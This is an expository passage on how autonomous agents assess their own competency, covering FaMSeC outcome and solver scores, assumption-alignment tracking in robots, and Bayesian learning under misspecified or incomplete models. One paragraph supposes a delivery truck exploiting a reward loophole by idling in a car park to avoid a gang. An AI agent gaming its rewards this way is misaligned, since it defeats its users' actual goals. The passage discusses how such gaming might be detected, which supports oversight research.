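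All these versions need a full set of predicted outcomes. The number of simulated steps is at most the number of runs multiplied by the length of the longest run, and tasks with more variable outcomes need more runs. The method is much harder to apply to an agent that has learned which actions to take without learning a model of their effects, because it has nothing to simulate with.

### Scoring the solver

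The truck uses an approximate policy because it cannot calculate the optimal one, so it cannot make the ideal comparison between the two. Israelsen and colleagues instead compare the truck's solver with a "trusted solver", a method that uses more time, memory or processing power than the truck can spare. This gives the truck a practical reference, though a weak trusted solver sets a low standard.

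They chose to compare the total rewards that each policy earns in simulation, because any kind of solver produces a policy and the truck can simulate any policy. They also considered comparing the values that the two policies assign to each state, but some solvers evaluate only the states they are likely to reach, so there may be no value to compare. Another option was to compare how many states each policy covers, but a policy can cover every state and still be bad.

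Because the truck cannot run the trusted solver before every delivery, the designers run it in advance on many practice networks and use the results to train a surrogate model, which quickly predicts what the trusted solver would earn on a new network. The idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a hard problem from features of that problem. The surrogate consists of two small neural networks, one for the average reward and the other for its spread. Their only inputs are the number of intersections and the probability that the truck goes where it tries to go.

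To train the surrogate, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections and kept 341, discarding those with so many roads that people would struggle to read the map and those where the truck started too close to the gang or its own destination. The surrogate doesn't take into account the distances between truck, gang and destination, which they acknowledge probably matter. Two networks of the same size can therefore get the same prediction even if the gang's clubhouse is beside the destination in one and across town in the other. The paper also gives two different figures for how far ahead the trusted solver looks, eight moves in the main text and three in the appendix.

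During an assessment, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, H, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell-shaped distributions with means μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>,

H² = 1 − √[2σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub> / (σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>²)] × exp[−(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)² / 4(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>²)].

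The distance alone can mislead. If one solver always earns almost exactly 1 and the other almost exactly 2, their distributions barely overlap and H is close to 1. But if rewards on other networks range from −1,000 to 1,000, the difference is trivial. The method therefore also uses f, the gap between the two averages divided by the range of rewards in the training data. It combines them as M = ±√f × H, with a plus sign if the truck's solver has the higher average and a minus sign if it has the lower one. The solver score is

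2 / (1 + e<sup>−5M</sup>).

A score of 1 means the truck's solver matches the trusted one. A score near 0 means it is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

The formulas that Israelsen and colleagues printed differ from those above in two ways and do not fit the values they report. They reverse the sign of M, which would give worse solvers higher scores. They also divide M by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5, so values of M between −1 and 1 would give scores only from about 0.90 to 1.10, whereas the reported scores run from 0 to 2. The version above fits those scores. The 2018 paper has the correct sign but also divides by 5.

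Suppose the trusted solver earns 500 on average, the truck's solver earns 300, both have a standard deviation of 400, and training rewards span 4,000 points. Then f = 0.05, H is about 0.18 and the score is about 0.90, so the truck's solver is slightly worse than the trusted one. If the truck's solver averaged −700 instead, f would be 0.3, H about 0.82 and the score about 0.19.

The bell-shaped approximation can be poor for this truck because its rewards tend to form two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. The formula also ignores spread when the two averages are equal, because f is then zero and the score is exactly 1. A solver that always chose the risky direct route would match one that always chose the safe detour, since both earn 100 on average. The solver score can therefore miss the kind of difference the outcome score was designed to detect.

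### How far ahead the truck has to look

To see whether the solver score changes with the quality of planning, Israelsen and colleagues varied how many moves ahead the truck's tree search looked. They used two networks, one with 13 intersections and one with 45, and simulated the trusted solver directly instead of using the surrogate.

On the small network, the trusted solver looked nine moves ahead. Solvers that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well, while those that looked one to three moves ahead did much worse. On the larger network, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only the solvers that looked 22 and 28 moves ahead came close to it. Solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did very badly, although a similar depth was enough on the small network. They did badly even though each solver now ran ten times as many simulations to choose its moves.

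Looking further ahead did not always improve the score. On the larger network, a truck that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than trucks that looked between four and nineteen moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the trucks with moderate foresight could detect the danger of capture but not find a way past it, so they delayed and lost points for every step they spent on the road. If this is right, adding a little computing power to the simplest truck might make it perform worse.

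Further tests on the small network used the surrogate, with a trusted solver that looked eight moves ahead. A solver that looked three moves ahead did slightly better than the trusted one when the truck went where it steered only 25% of the time, and slightly worse when it did so 75% of the time. A solver that looked only one move ahead did moderately worse than the trusted one at 25% and much worse at 75%. Careful planning probably matters more when the truck is more likely to go where it steers.

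These tests do not show how the surrogate would perform on the larger network, because that network has 45 intersections and those in the training data had 8 to 35. Israelsen and colleagues note that their approach assumes later tasks will resemble the training tasks, and that a model with a better measure of its own uncertainty might be more suitable for tasks that do not.

### Why the other indicators are harder

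The truck can calculate the outcome and solver scores by comparing sets of rewards that it generates by simulation. It can't check its model or its objective this way. It has to judge the model's validity by how well the model fits records of real runs. To judge alignment with user intent, it needs some way to tell whether the model covers everything the user cares about and whether the rewards reflect the user's preferences.

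Past experience is a different kind of evidence because it comes from complete attempts at a task, so a real delivery tests the truck's model and policy together. The evidence can also come from other tasks or other agents. Suppose high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing vehicles and wait in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's designers may not know this, and its model doesn't include it. But the truck may have met an ambush while delivering something else, or another company's truck may have reported one. The truck could then lower its confidence that it will succeed on routes through such places, even before anyone repairs the model.

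Israelsen and colleagues have no formula for this indicator. The designers would have to decide which earlier tasks were similar enough to count, and how much another truck's failure should affect this truck's confidence. Both are hard to judge because two road networks may look alike but differ in the one respect that matters.

The indicator also has to distinguish a bad record from no record. The 2018 version scores past experience from −1 to 1, giving 0 to a truck attempting a task for the first time and a negative score to one that has done badly on the same roads. The later paper describes both cases as "lower". The distinction may matter to a dispatcher, who could learn more from a cheap trial run with an untested truck than from repeating a known failure.

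A truck with enough experience could use that experience to correct the other scores. For example, if its outcome score had been high before a series of captures, the truck could give less weight to its simulations on similar roads. Israelsen and colleagues suggest training another model to predict these corrections, but they have not built one.

### When one score distorts another

The outcome score assumes that the truck has an optimal policy. Israelsen and colleagues tested what happens without one by stopping the solver before it had settled on a good policy. They used the network with several escape routes, where the truck's confidence had previously been high. Every simulated run earned less than zero, so the outcome score was −1.

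The score correctly predicted how that policy would do. But a dispatcher who saw only this number might conclude that the delivery was impossible on that road network and cancel it, when the truck only needed more time to plan. The solver score would help because a low value would show that the problem was the policy. With an optimal policy, a score of −1 would mean that the truck could not meet the standard on those roads.

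The outcome score can be misleading if the solver is poor, but the solver score is no less reliable when the outcome score is poor. Both scores depend on the model. If the model understates the gang's speed, the truck's solver might closely match the trusted one while both choose routes on which the gang would catch the truck.

This makes the indicators hard to combine into one number. An average could hide a serious fault behind several good scores. Israelsen and colleagues suggest listing all the indicators or reporting only the worst. Reporting the worst is more cautious, but the designers would first have to put the scores on a common scale, since 0 means neutral confidence for the outcome but complete failure for the solver. Reporting only the worst would also have given the dispatcher the wrong explanation for the unfinished policy if the outcome score were the lowest.

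### Do the scores help a supervisor?

Israelsen tested the scores on 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant acted as dispatcher for a simulated truck and decided 40 times whether to send it out or cancel the run. They saw maps with the positions of the truck, gang and destination. Participants received the outcome report, the solver report, both or neither, and the reports used words instead of numbers. Successful deliveries increased their pay. The penalty was heavy for approving a run that ended in capture and light for cancelling.

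According to Israelsen and Ahmed, the reports had a strong positive effect on the total delivery score, a weaker one on people's reported trust in the truck, and a negligible effect on decision time. The group that received both reports performed significantly better than the others. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase in trust as a good sign, since the delivery task was difficult and a large increase might have meant that people trusted the truck simply because it produced reports.

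That interpretation is plausible, but a comparison with meaningless reports would test it better. A later study by Nicholas Conlon and colleagues included randomly generated reports for this reason, and another study used a physical robot whose successes and failures participants could see. Israelsen and colleagues say that both produced similar findings. The original experiment shows that people can use these scores to make better decisions. But because both the reports and the deliveries came from simulations, it provides little evidence about what happens when the truck's model is wrong.

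The scores also need to be checked against results. For each of the 341 practice networks, Israelsen and colleagues plotted the outcome of one simulated delivery against the network's two scores. Successes were more common where both scores were high, although a few trucks with low scores also succeeded. They made the plot only after settling on the formulas, so they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit it. The version of the outcome score that counts only successes and failures is easier to check, because a score of s corresponds to a success probability of (1 + s)/2. For example, a score of 0.4 means a 70% chance of success. The Brier score can measure how accurate such forecasts are.

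FaMSeC gives some protection against overconfidence because a low score for the model or solver can cast doubt on a high outcome score, and because the agent cannot lower its own standards. Israelsen and colleagues warn that this protection is limited because the data behind the scores still come largely from the agent's own picture of the task, which may be untrustworthy from the start.

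## Can an agent check the assumptions it was built on?

Both of Israelsen and colleagues' scores rely on the truck's model being correct. A more direct approach is to list the design's assumptions and have the agent check each one as it works. Roboticists at Brigham Young University and Texas A&M University developed this approach, called assumption-alignment tracking. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with a simulated robot. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) applied it to two more tasks, one of them with a real robot arm.

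### Checking a written list

The simulated robot has to drive through a maze to its charger before a deadline, guided by an overhead camera. One program turns the camera image into a map, another plans a path, and a third steers. The mapping program assumes that the image is up to date and fairly free of noise, that the robot is blue and the charger red, and that nothing else in the maze has either colour. The planner assumes that only the robot moves and that 1,500 rounds of search are enough to find a path. The steering program assumes that the robot goes straight when told to.

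For nearly every assumption, the designers write a small program called an alignment checker, which uses recent observations to test whether the assumption holds. Some checkers test a program's inputs, such as the noise in the image, and others test its outputs, such as whether the map keeps stationary objects in the same place over time. The designers also add progress checkers, which here measure the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered. Cao and colleagues regard these as a kind of catch-all because many different faults slow the robot down.

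The robot smooths the readings from its alignment checkers because single readings can be noisy. If v<sub>t</sub> is a checker's reading at time t, the smoothed value is f<sub>t</sub> = 0.3f<sub>t−1</sub> + 0.7v<sub>t</sub>.

To predict when it will arrive, the robot starts with the time the rest of the trip should take if every assumption holds, C. It multiplies this by a scaling coefficient, η, and adds the time already spent:

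predicted total time = t + η × C.

The robot learns η from earlier runs. After a run ends, it can calculate η for any moment in that run by dividing the time it actually still needed by its estimate at that moment. During a new run, it looks for the earlier moments whose readings were most like the present ones. Each match gives a value of η and therefore a predicted arrival time, and closer matches get more weight. The estimated chance of success is the total weight of the matches whose predicted arrival time is before the deadline.

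Suppose the robot has been driving for 60 seconds, is expected to need another 100, and has a deadline of 220 seconds. Three matches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have η values of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, which give total times of 180, 210 and 260 seconds. Only the first two meet the deadline, so the estimated chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

### How well tracking predicted success

The experimenters ran the robot 41 times in each of four mazes. They added noise or distortion to the camera image, changed the robot's speed, or made it drift to one side. They used two mazes for training data and the other two for tests. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The slowest times are understated because they stopped any run that reached 400 seconds.

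In the next task, a simulated robot moved one square at a time through a grid. It planned its moves for one world and carried them out in another, which might have different walls, available moves, rewards or chances of slipping. The training runs had at most one such difference and the test runs had two. In the third task, a Sawyer industrial robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. The arm made 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the experimenters altered camera settings such as hue and brightness in 20 of each.

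Cao and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well the predictions separated successful runs from failures. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In all three tasks, the AUC was high by halfway through the allotted time.

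For comparison, they also made predictions from the progress checkers alone. These were much worse early in the maze and block tasks, where the camera could see the whole scene before the robot acted. The grid robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move before it could discover it was in the wrong world.

Alignment checkers also responded faster when conditions changed during a run. When the experimenters added camera noise after 60 seconds, the alignment-based prediction dropped at once, while the progress-based prediction stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well. When they removed noise that had been there from the start, the alignment-based prediction recovered first.

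Tracking went wrong in three other cases:

- The experimenters damaged the maze robot's wheels so badly that it went in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot went on predicting success for a long time. In its training data, the drift had never been anywhere near this severe.
- They added walls to the grid. A checker noticed one move later and the alignment-based prediction fell, but it recovered after two moves because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. The robot then began hitting a wall. No alignment checker covered collisions, so this prediction took about seven more moves to respond.
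- A person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for a stationary world malfunctioned, and the training data contained nothing similar, so the alignment checkers alone predicted success. Adding the progress checkers revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds.

The damaged wheels are the most worrying case because the checkers correctly detected a problem, but the robot had no experience to show how much it mattered. Collecting that experience means running robots in conditions likely to make them fail. In *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, Cao, Crandall and colleagues (2023) describe this as difficult and often impossible, so they use the checkers to detect anomalies, with data from safe experiments.

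### Predicting when the prediction is wrong

A robot might have recognised the wheel damage as unfamiliar by measuring how far its readings were from those of any earlier run. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use this distance in a second-level assessment, which estimates the probability that the robot's first prediction of success or failure is correct. The assessment also uses the confidence of the first prediction, the share of the task completed, and the time elapsed as a share of the predicted total. They train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on additional data to learn when first predictions tend to be right.

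They tested it on the maze and block tasks and measured both calibration and AUC. They calculated calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands by stated probability, finding the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each band, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

| Method | Maze: AUC | Maze: calibration error | Arm: AUC | Arm: calibration error |
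|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First assessment with the additional data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First assessment after Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Platt calibration fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into more accurate ones. It keeps them in the same order, so it hardly affects the AUC.

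For the arm, 0.774 measures how well the first assessment separates successful runs from failures, while 0.948 measures how well the second separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the rise does not by itself show an improvement. In the maze, simply giving the first assessment the additional data produced the highest AUC. Platt calibration also corrected the stated probabilities about as well as the second assessment did.

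The second assessment adds a warning about individual predictions. The first assessment's confidence was a poor substitute for that warning. A version of the second assessment that used only that confidence had an AUC of 0.567 in the maze and 0.574 for the arm, barely better than guessing.

The arm's data came from two conditions, normal operation and camera failure, so they provide little evidence of how well the second assessment would work on a new kind of fault. The second assessment is also a learned model with its own assumptions, and a third assessment that checked the second would have the same problem.

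### Too many assumptions to track?

Israelsen and colleagues considered assumption tracking but chose a different approach. They argue that a sophisticated agent may depend on a huge number of assumptions, and that the programs needed to check them could easily require more computation than the agent itself. The maze robot gives this some support, since its tracking code took more than 2,700 lines, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot. However, lines of code measure the designers' effort rather than the robot's computing time, and designers may be able to reduce that effort by reusing checkers. Cao and colleagues suggest supplying widely used robot software with a list of its assumptions and a set of ready-made checkers.

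They also found that the maze robot didn't need all its checkers. Violations tend to occur together, since a noisy camera can make working wheels appear faulty. After a tenth of the allotted time, every subset of checkers they tried separated successes from failures well, and the sensor checkers alone offered a good balance between accuracy and effort. But they introduced only camera and wheel faults, and the sensor checkers might do much worse on a slippery floor.

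Israelsen and colleagues add that designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter or list all the ways they might fail. With tracking, the robot can learn some of this from experience. If a violation did no harm in earlier runs, the matching moments will have η close to 1 and the prediction will remain high. But the robot gives every alignment checker the same weight when it looks for matches, so a trivial violation can lead it to the wrong ones. It also can't learn about violations that didn't occur in training.

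Tracking deals well with the objection that a broken assumption need not cause failure, because it estimates the probability of success from past results instead of treating every violation as a failure. In one run with the robot arm, the lighting changed slightly, and the checkers for brightness and the state of the table detected violations. Other checkers could still find all the blocks, and the training data included similar cases, so the robot continued to predict success. It finished in just under a minute.

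Tracking has no comparable way to detect loopholes in the rewards. Suppose the truck's designers forgot to deduct points for time spent in car parks. The truck might wait in one all day to avoid the gang while its map, sensors and engine all worked as intended. A progress checker could detect that the truck was no nearer its destination, but only because someone had defined progress separately from the rewards. *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, 2020) suggests a similar test. If the agent's observations match its model but a separate program for recognising completed tasks keeps registering failures, the agent can conclude that its rewards are wrong.

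Israelsen and colleagues also point out that before human supervisors give an agent a job, they normally think about what it is likely to do rather than examine its assumptions. A list of 20 violated assumptions might therefore be less useful to the dispatcher than a forecast, although the list could help explain the forecast. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024), in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use the robot's self-assessment for this purpose.

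The grid robot's designers could easily have written an alignment checker for collisions, but not one for something that had never occurred to them.

### Small worlds

Leonard Savage gave decision theorists a way to describe what a model leaves out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted the "grand world", in which each state specifies everything that could matter to a person, with a "small world", in which each state specifies only what the person has chosen to consider. A small-world state is a group of grand-world states that the person treats as one. In the truck's model, for example, the state with the truck at the bakery and the gang at the bridge covers both rainy and dry days.

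The outcomes in a small world are simplified too. In one of Savage's examples, a man decides whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. He may think of each car as a definite prize, although how much he enjoys it will depend on many things he can't foresee.

Savage thought it would be ridiculous to plan even a picnic in the grand world, so people have to use small worlds. But he could not find a practical test of whether a small world was adequate. A person's choices may be perfectly consistent within a small world and still imply the wrong probabilities.

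Suppose a baker treats a van full of doughnuts as a single prize, although it is worth 100 on a dry day and 50 on a rainy day, when fewer customers come. The chance of rain is 0.5. A bet that pays the van if it rains is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 to her. A lottery that pays the van with probability q, whatever the weather, is worth q × 75, so she is indifferent between the two when q is one third. Anyone who knew only her small world would conclude that she thought the chance of rain was one third. Her choices would be consistent, so the error would appear only in a larger world that included the effect of weather on sales.

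Savage's small worlds are coarse, but they include every state, since each rainy day belongs to some group. The baker could undo the grouping if she thought of the weather, but the truck couldn't, because nothing in its software represents weather.

### Why unawareness is hard to model

Unawareness means having no representation of a possibility, rather than giving it a low probability. Economists usually describe a person's knowledge with a single set of states, S. An event is a subset of S, and the person knows the event if it is true in every state they consider possible. In the most common version of this model, people who don't know an event always know that they don't know it. This is reasonable for a truck that is unsure whether a bridge is open, but wrong for one whose model doesn't include ambushes.

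Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that the problem goes deeper than this version of the model. (Lipman is the economist who analysed the regress of deciding how to decide.) Their argument uses four conditions:

- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
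- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: an agent knows anything that is true in every state.

Suppose the truck is unaware of the ambush, and let A be the event that it is unaware of the ambush. By AU introspection, the truck is also unaware of A. By plausibility, it does not know that it does not know A. But KU introspection implies that the truck never knows A, so "the truck does not know A" is true in every state. By necessitation, the truck knows this, which is a contradiction. In symbols, where K(E) and U(E) are the sets of states in which the agent knows E and is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not",

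U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

An agent that meets all four conditions is therefore never unaware of anything. It doesn't help much to replace necessitation with the condition that an agent that knows an event also knows everything that follows from it. Every event implies S, so an agent that was unaware of one thing would know nothing.

Some theorists dispute what follows from this. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that a truly unaware agent violates necessitation, so necessitation can't be used to refute the standard model. He proposes a weaker version of the condition that allows for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends the standard model for two of them. Other theorists use several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others,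 which lets the theorists describe the ambush in terms the truck lacks.

This is a dispute about how an outside theorist should describe an unaware agent. None of these models gives the agent a way to find the missing event. KU introspection is also hard to give up, because a truck that knew it was unaware of the ambush would have to be aware of the ambush. The truck could still know that it was probably unaware of something without identifying any particular event.

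### Making room for a new possibility

Sometimes the agent learns of a possibility it had missed, perhaps because another truck has reported an ambush. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't deal with this, because it only redistributes probability among the states the agent already has, and the ambush was not one of them.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when an agent adds new states, it should scale down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the truck assigned probability 0.6 to the gang chasing it, 0.3 to the gang giving up early and 0.1 to the gang being absent. If it then adds an ambush with probability 0.2, it multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8 to get 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. A chase is still twice as likely as the gang giving up early. If the truck later rules out an ambush,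 ordinary updating restores the original probabilities.

If the truck learns to distinguish two versions of an old state, the rule requires the new probabilities to add up to the old one. For example, a chase with probability 0.6 might split into a chase by the main road with probability 0.4 and a chase by a shortcut with probability 0.2.

The rule does not determine how likely the new possibility is, and the truck's overall chance of success can depend heavily on that probability. If the truck's chance is 0.5 in a chase, 0.9 if the gang gives up early and 1 if the gang is absent, its overall chance is 0.67. If its chance in an ambush is only 0.1, adding an ambush with probability 0.2 lowers the overall chance to about 0.56. An ambush probability of 0.05 would lower it to 0.64, and a probability of 0.5 would lower it to 0.39.

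Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. If the gang has started to set ambushes because fuel is expensive, it is probably also more likely to abandon a chase. The truck has no variable for fuel prices either, so it can't correct the ratios by treating the price as separate evidence and updating on it afterwards. The rule works best when the new possibility has no bearing on the relative probabilities of the old ones.

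### Does "something else" help?

An agent could reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis covering everything it has not listed. This at least limits its confidence. Suppose the truck's chance of success is 0.67 under the listed possibilities, and the agent reserves 0.1 for everything else. The truck's overall chance of success is then between 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.60, if it always fails when something unlisted happens, and 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.70, if it always succeeds.

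The catch-all is less useful for learning. To update its probability, the truck needs to know how likely its observations would be if "something else" were true. Suppose the gang makes a series of moves that had a probability of only 0.001 under the listed possibilities. If the moves had a probability of 0.01 under "something else", the catch-all's probability would rise from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.53.

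If they had a probability of 0.0001 instead, it would fall to about 0.01. The catch-all makes no predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure. The truck could assume that all moves are equally likely, but then it would be testing the specific hypothesis that the gang moves at random.

The catch-all also doesn't help the truck decide what to do. A truck that expects an ambush can avoid narrow streets, but no particular route protects it against "something else". The truck might at least use its record to set the size of the reserve. If 6 of its last 200 runs failed for reasons that were not on its list, it could reserve about 3% for such failures. This is reasonable only if such failures continue at roughly the same rate.

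Progress checkers are a more informative kind of catch-all. They measure something definite, such as the time since the arm last put a block in place, and can respond whatever the cause. This is how the arm could detect a problem when a person kept moving its blocks. But progress checkers can respond only after the cause has affected the robot's progress.

### Coverage

Israelsen and colleagues use "coverage" for the extent to which an MDP's components are necessary and sufficient to describe everything relevant to a task. They distinguish this from correctness, which is whether the preferences expressed in the model match the user's. Suppose the bakery owner wants the doughnuts to arrive uncrushed. The model's coverage is inadequate because the truck's states record only positions and its actions only directions, so no choice of rewards could penalise hard braking. If the model recorded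 braking but the rewards ignored it, coverage would be adequate and the rewards would be incorrect.

Israelsen and colleagues know of no method that can measure coverage, but they describe how a good measure should behave. It should rise when designers add relevant states and fall when they remove them. It should also give the same score to models that describe the task equally well in different terms. Counting states would not work, because recording the truck's colour would add states and raise the score without improving the model.

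Of the two parts of the definition, sufficiency is harder to test than necessity. An agent can test whether a variable is necessary by removing it and checking whether its predictions or decisions get worse. To test whether its variables are sufficient, it would have to compare its model with one containing variables it doesn't have. Records of past runs may show that something is missing, but not if the missing factor never changed. For example, a truck that has driven only in dry weather can't learn from its records that rain matters.

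Israelsen and colleagues raise the possibility of training a neural network to measure how far a candidate model is from an acceptable one. This might help designers compare simplified models, but someone must first supply an acceptable model. A similar difficulty arises in a research programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams to measure whether an agent's self-assessment captures every influence on its competency. Experimenters can list the influences in a test they designed, but not for an unfamiliar city.

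Israelsen and colleagues also suggest using language models to ask users about their goals. This could uncover requirements that the designers missed, since the bakery owner knows things about doughnuts that a software engineer doesn't. But the owner may not think to mention hard braking until it has crushed a delivery.

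## Can an agent learn from experience that its model is wrong?

A false assumption that nobody listed may still affect the agent's results, so enough experience might correct the model. Many agents learn by Bayesian updating. They begin with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each new observation, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true. If the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true, updating can only shift probability among false ones.

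### Near-certainty about a false hypothesis

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6. It starts with equal odds. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

(0.6<sup>50</sup> × 0.4<sup>50</sup>) / (0.3<sup>50</sup> × 0.7<sup>50</sup>) = (0.24 / 0.21)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 794 to 1.

Yet a coin with a heads probability of 0.6 gives 60 heads in 100 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9, so the result is about two standard deviations too low. The agent is almost certain of a hypothesis that fits its data badly, because updating compares the hypotheses only with each other. More data make the mismatch worse. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favor of that hypothesis are about 10<sup>29</sup> to 1, and the result is more than six standard deviations too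 low.

Robert Berk worked out where such an agent ends up. His result is usually stated in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a hypothesis Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. The divergence is zero if Q matches P exactly, and otherwise positive. For the fair coin, it is about 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3. The difference of 0.067 is the average rate at which each toss adds to the logarithm of the odds, and over 100 tosses it gives e<sup>6.68</sup>, or about 794 again.

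*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much richer models.

If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the agent considers 0.4 and 0.6 instead. The odds in favour of 0.6 are then 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of ten heads gives odds of 58 to 1 for 0.6, and a lead of ten tails gives the same odds for 0.4. With a fair coin, the lead switches between heads and tails repeatedly, so the agent will at times be almost certain of 0.6 and at other times almost certain of 0.4.

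The closest hypothesis may also be a bad one to act on. Suppose someone offers the first agent a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. Before seeing any tosses, the agent put the chance of heads at 0.45 and would have refused. After 100 tosses, it puts the chance at almost 0.6, so it buys and loses an average of 0.05 per ticket, a loss it would have avoided without the evidence.

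Updating breaks down visibly only if the agent observes something that every hypothesis rules out. The probabilities are then all zero, and no rescaling can make them add up to 1. A program could treat this as a warning that its model is wrong. Theories of misspecified learning usually assume that such observations never occur, as *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) does. A designer can also prevent the breakdown by giving every outcome some small probability, but this removes the warning.

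### Testing the model against data

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that the remedy for a wrong model has to come from outside the updating rule. They compare a Bayesian program to a representative whose employer can't fully supervise it. The program calculates as if one of its hypotheses were exactly right. The statistician using it knows this is almost never true, so they have to check its results.

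One way to test a model is a posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and compares the simulated and real data on a summary called a test statistic. In the coin example, with the number of heads as the test statistic, only about 3% of the simulated data sets have 50 heads or fewer. The check tests goodness of fit and does not require a better hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

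In their own example, from American elections, they first fitted a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the survey responses against the model's predictions, they saw a poor fit, so they allowed the effect to vary by state. They found that the voting gap between rich and poor people was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. The graphs helped them locate the problem, but they had to think of the improvement themselves. A machine agent could run the same kind of check and still have no better model to switch to.

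Gelman and Shalizi add that all models in social science are false, so researchers with enough data can reject any of them. They recommend looking for errors that would undermine the conclusions researchers want to draw. For the delivery truck, a small error in the gang's usual speed may not matter, but overlooking its tendency to wait at bridges could be decisive.

Whether an agent discovers that its model is wrong can depend on which test statistic it checks. Suppose an agent allows for every heads probability from 0 to 1 but assumes that tosses are independent, and the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, the agent's estimate settles near 0.5. The number of heads is 50, exactly as expected, but the number of switches between heads and tails is 99, about ten standard deviations above the expected value of about 50. The number of heads is a poor test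 because the agent already used it to fit the model. Statisticians disagree about whether reusing data in this way makes posterior predictive checks too weak in general.

Passing a test makes a model more credible only if the test would probably have caught an error. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test severe. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent tests the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.6, using a rule that would reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The test has about a 62% chance of detecting the error with 100 tosses, but only about 5% with ten. Errors about rare events take even more data to detect. If the truck's model puts the chance of capture at 1% per run and the true figure is 3%, there is a 40% chance that the gang won't catch the truck in any of 30 runs.

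The truck can't run any of these tests before its first delivery on a new road network, so a dispatcher who gets a report only when the model fails a test should not be reassured by the lack of one.

### Measuring surprise

During a run, the truck could test its model against each observation as it comes in. A low probability alone is a poor warning sign, because almost any detailed record is improbable. Each particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. The surprise index avoids this problem by comparing an observation with everything else that could have happened. It is the total probability of all the outcomes that are less probable than the one observed:

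SI(e) = Σ P(e′), over all e′ with P(e′) < P(e).

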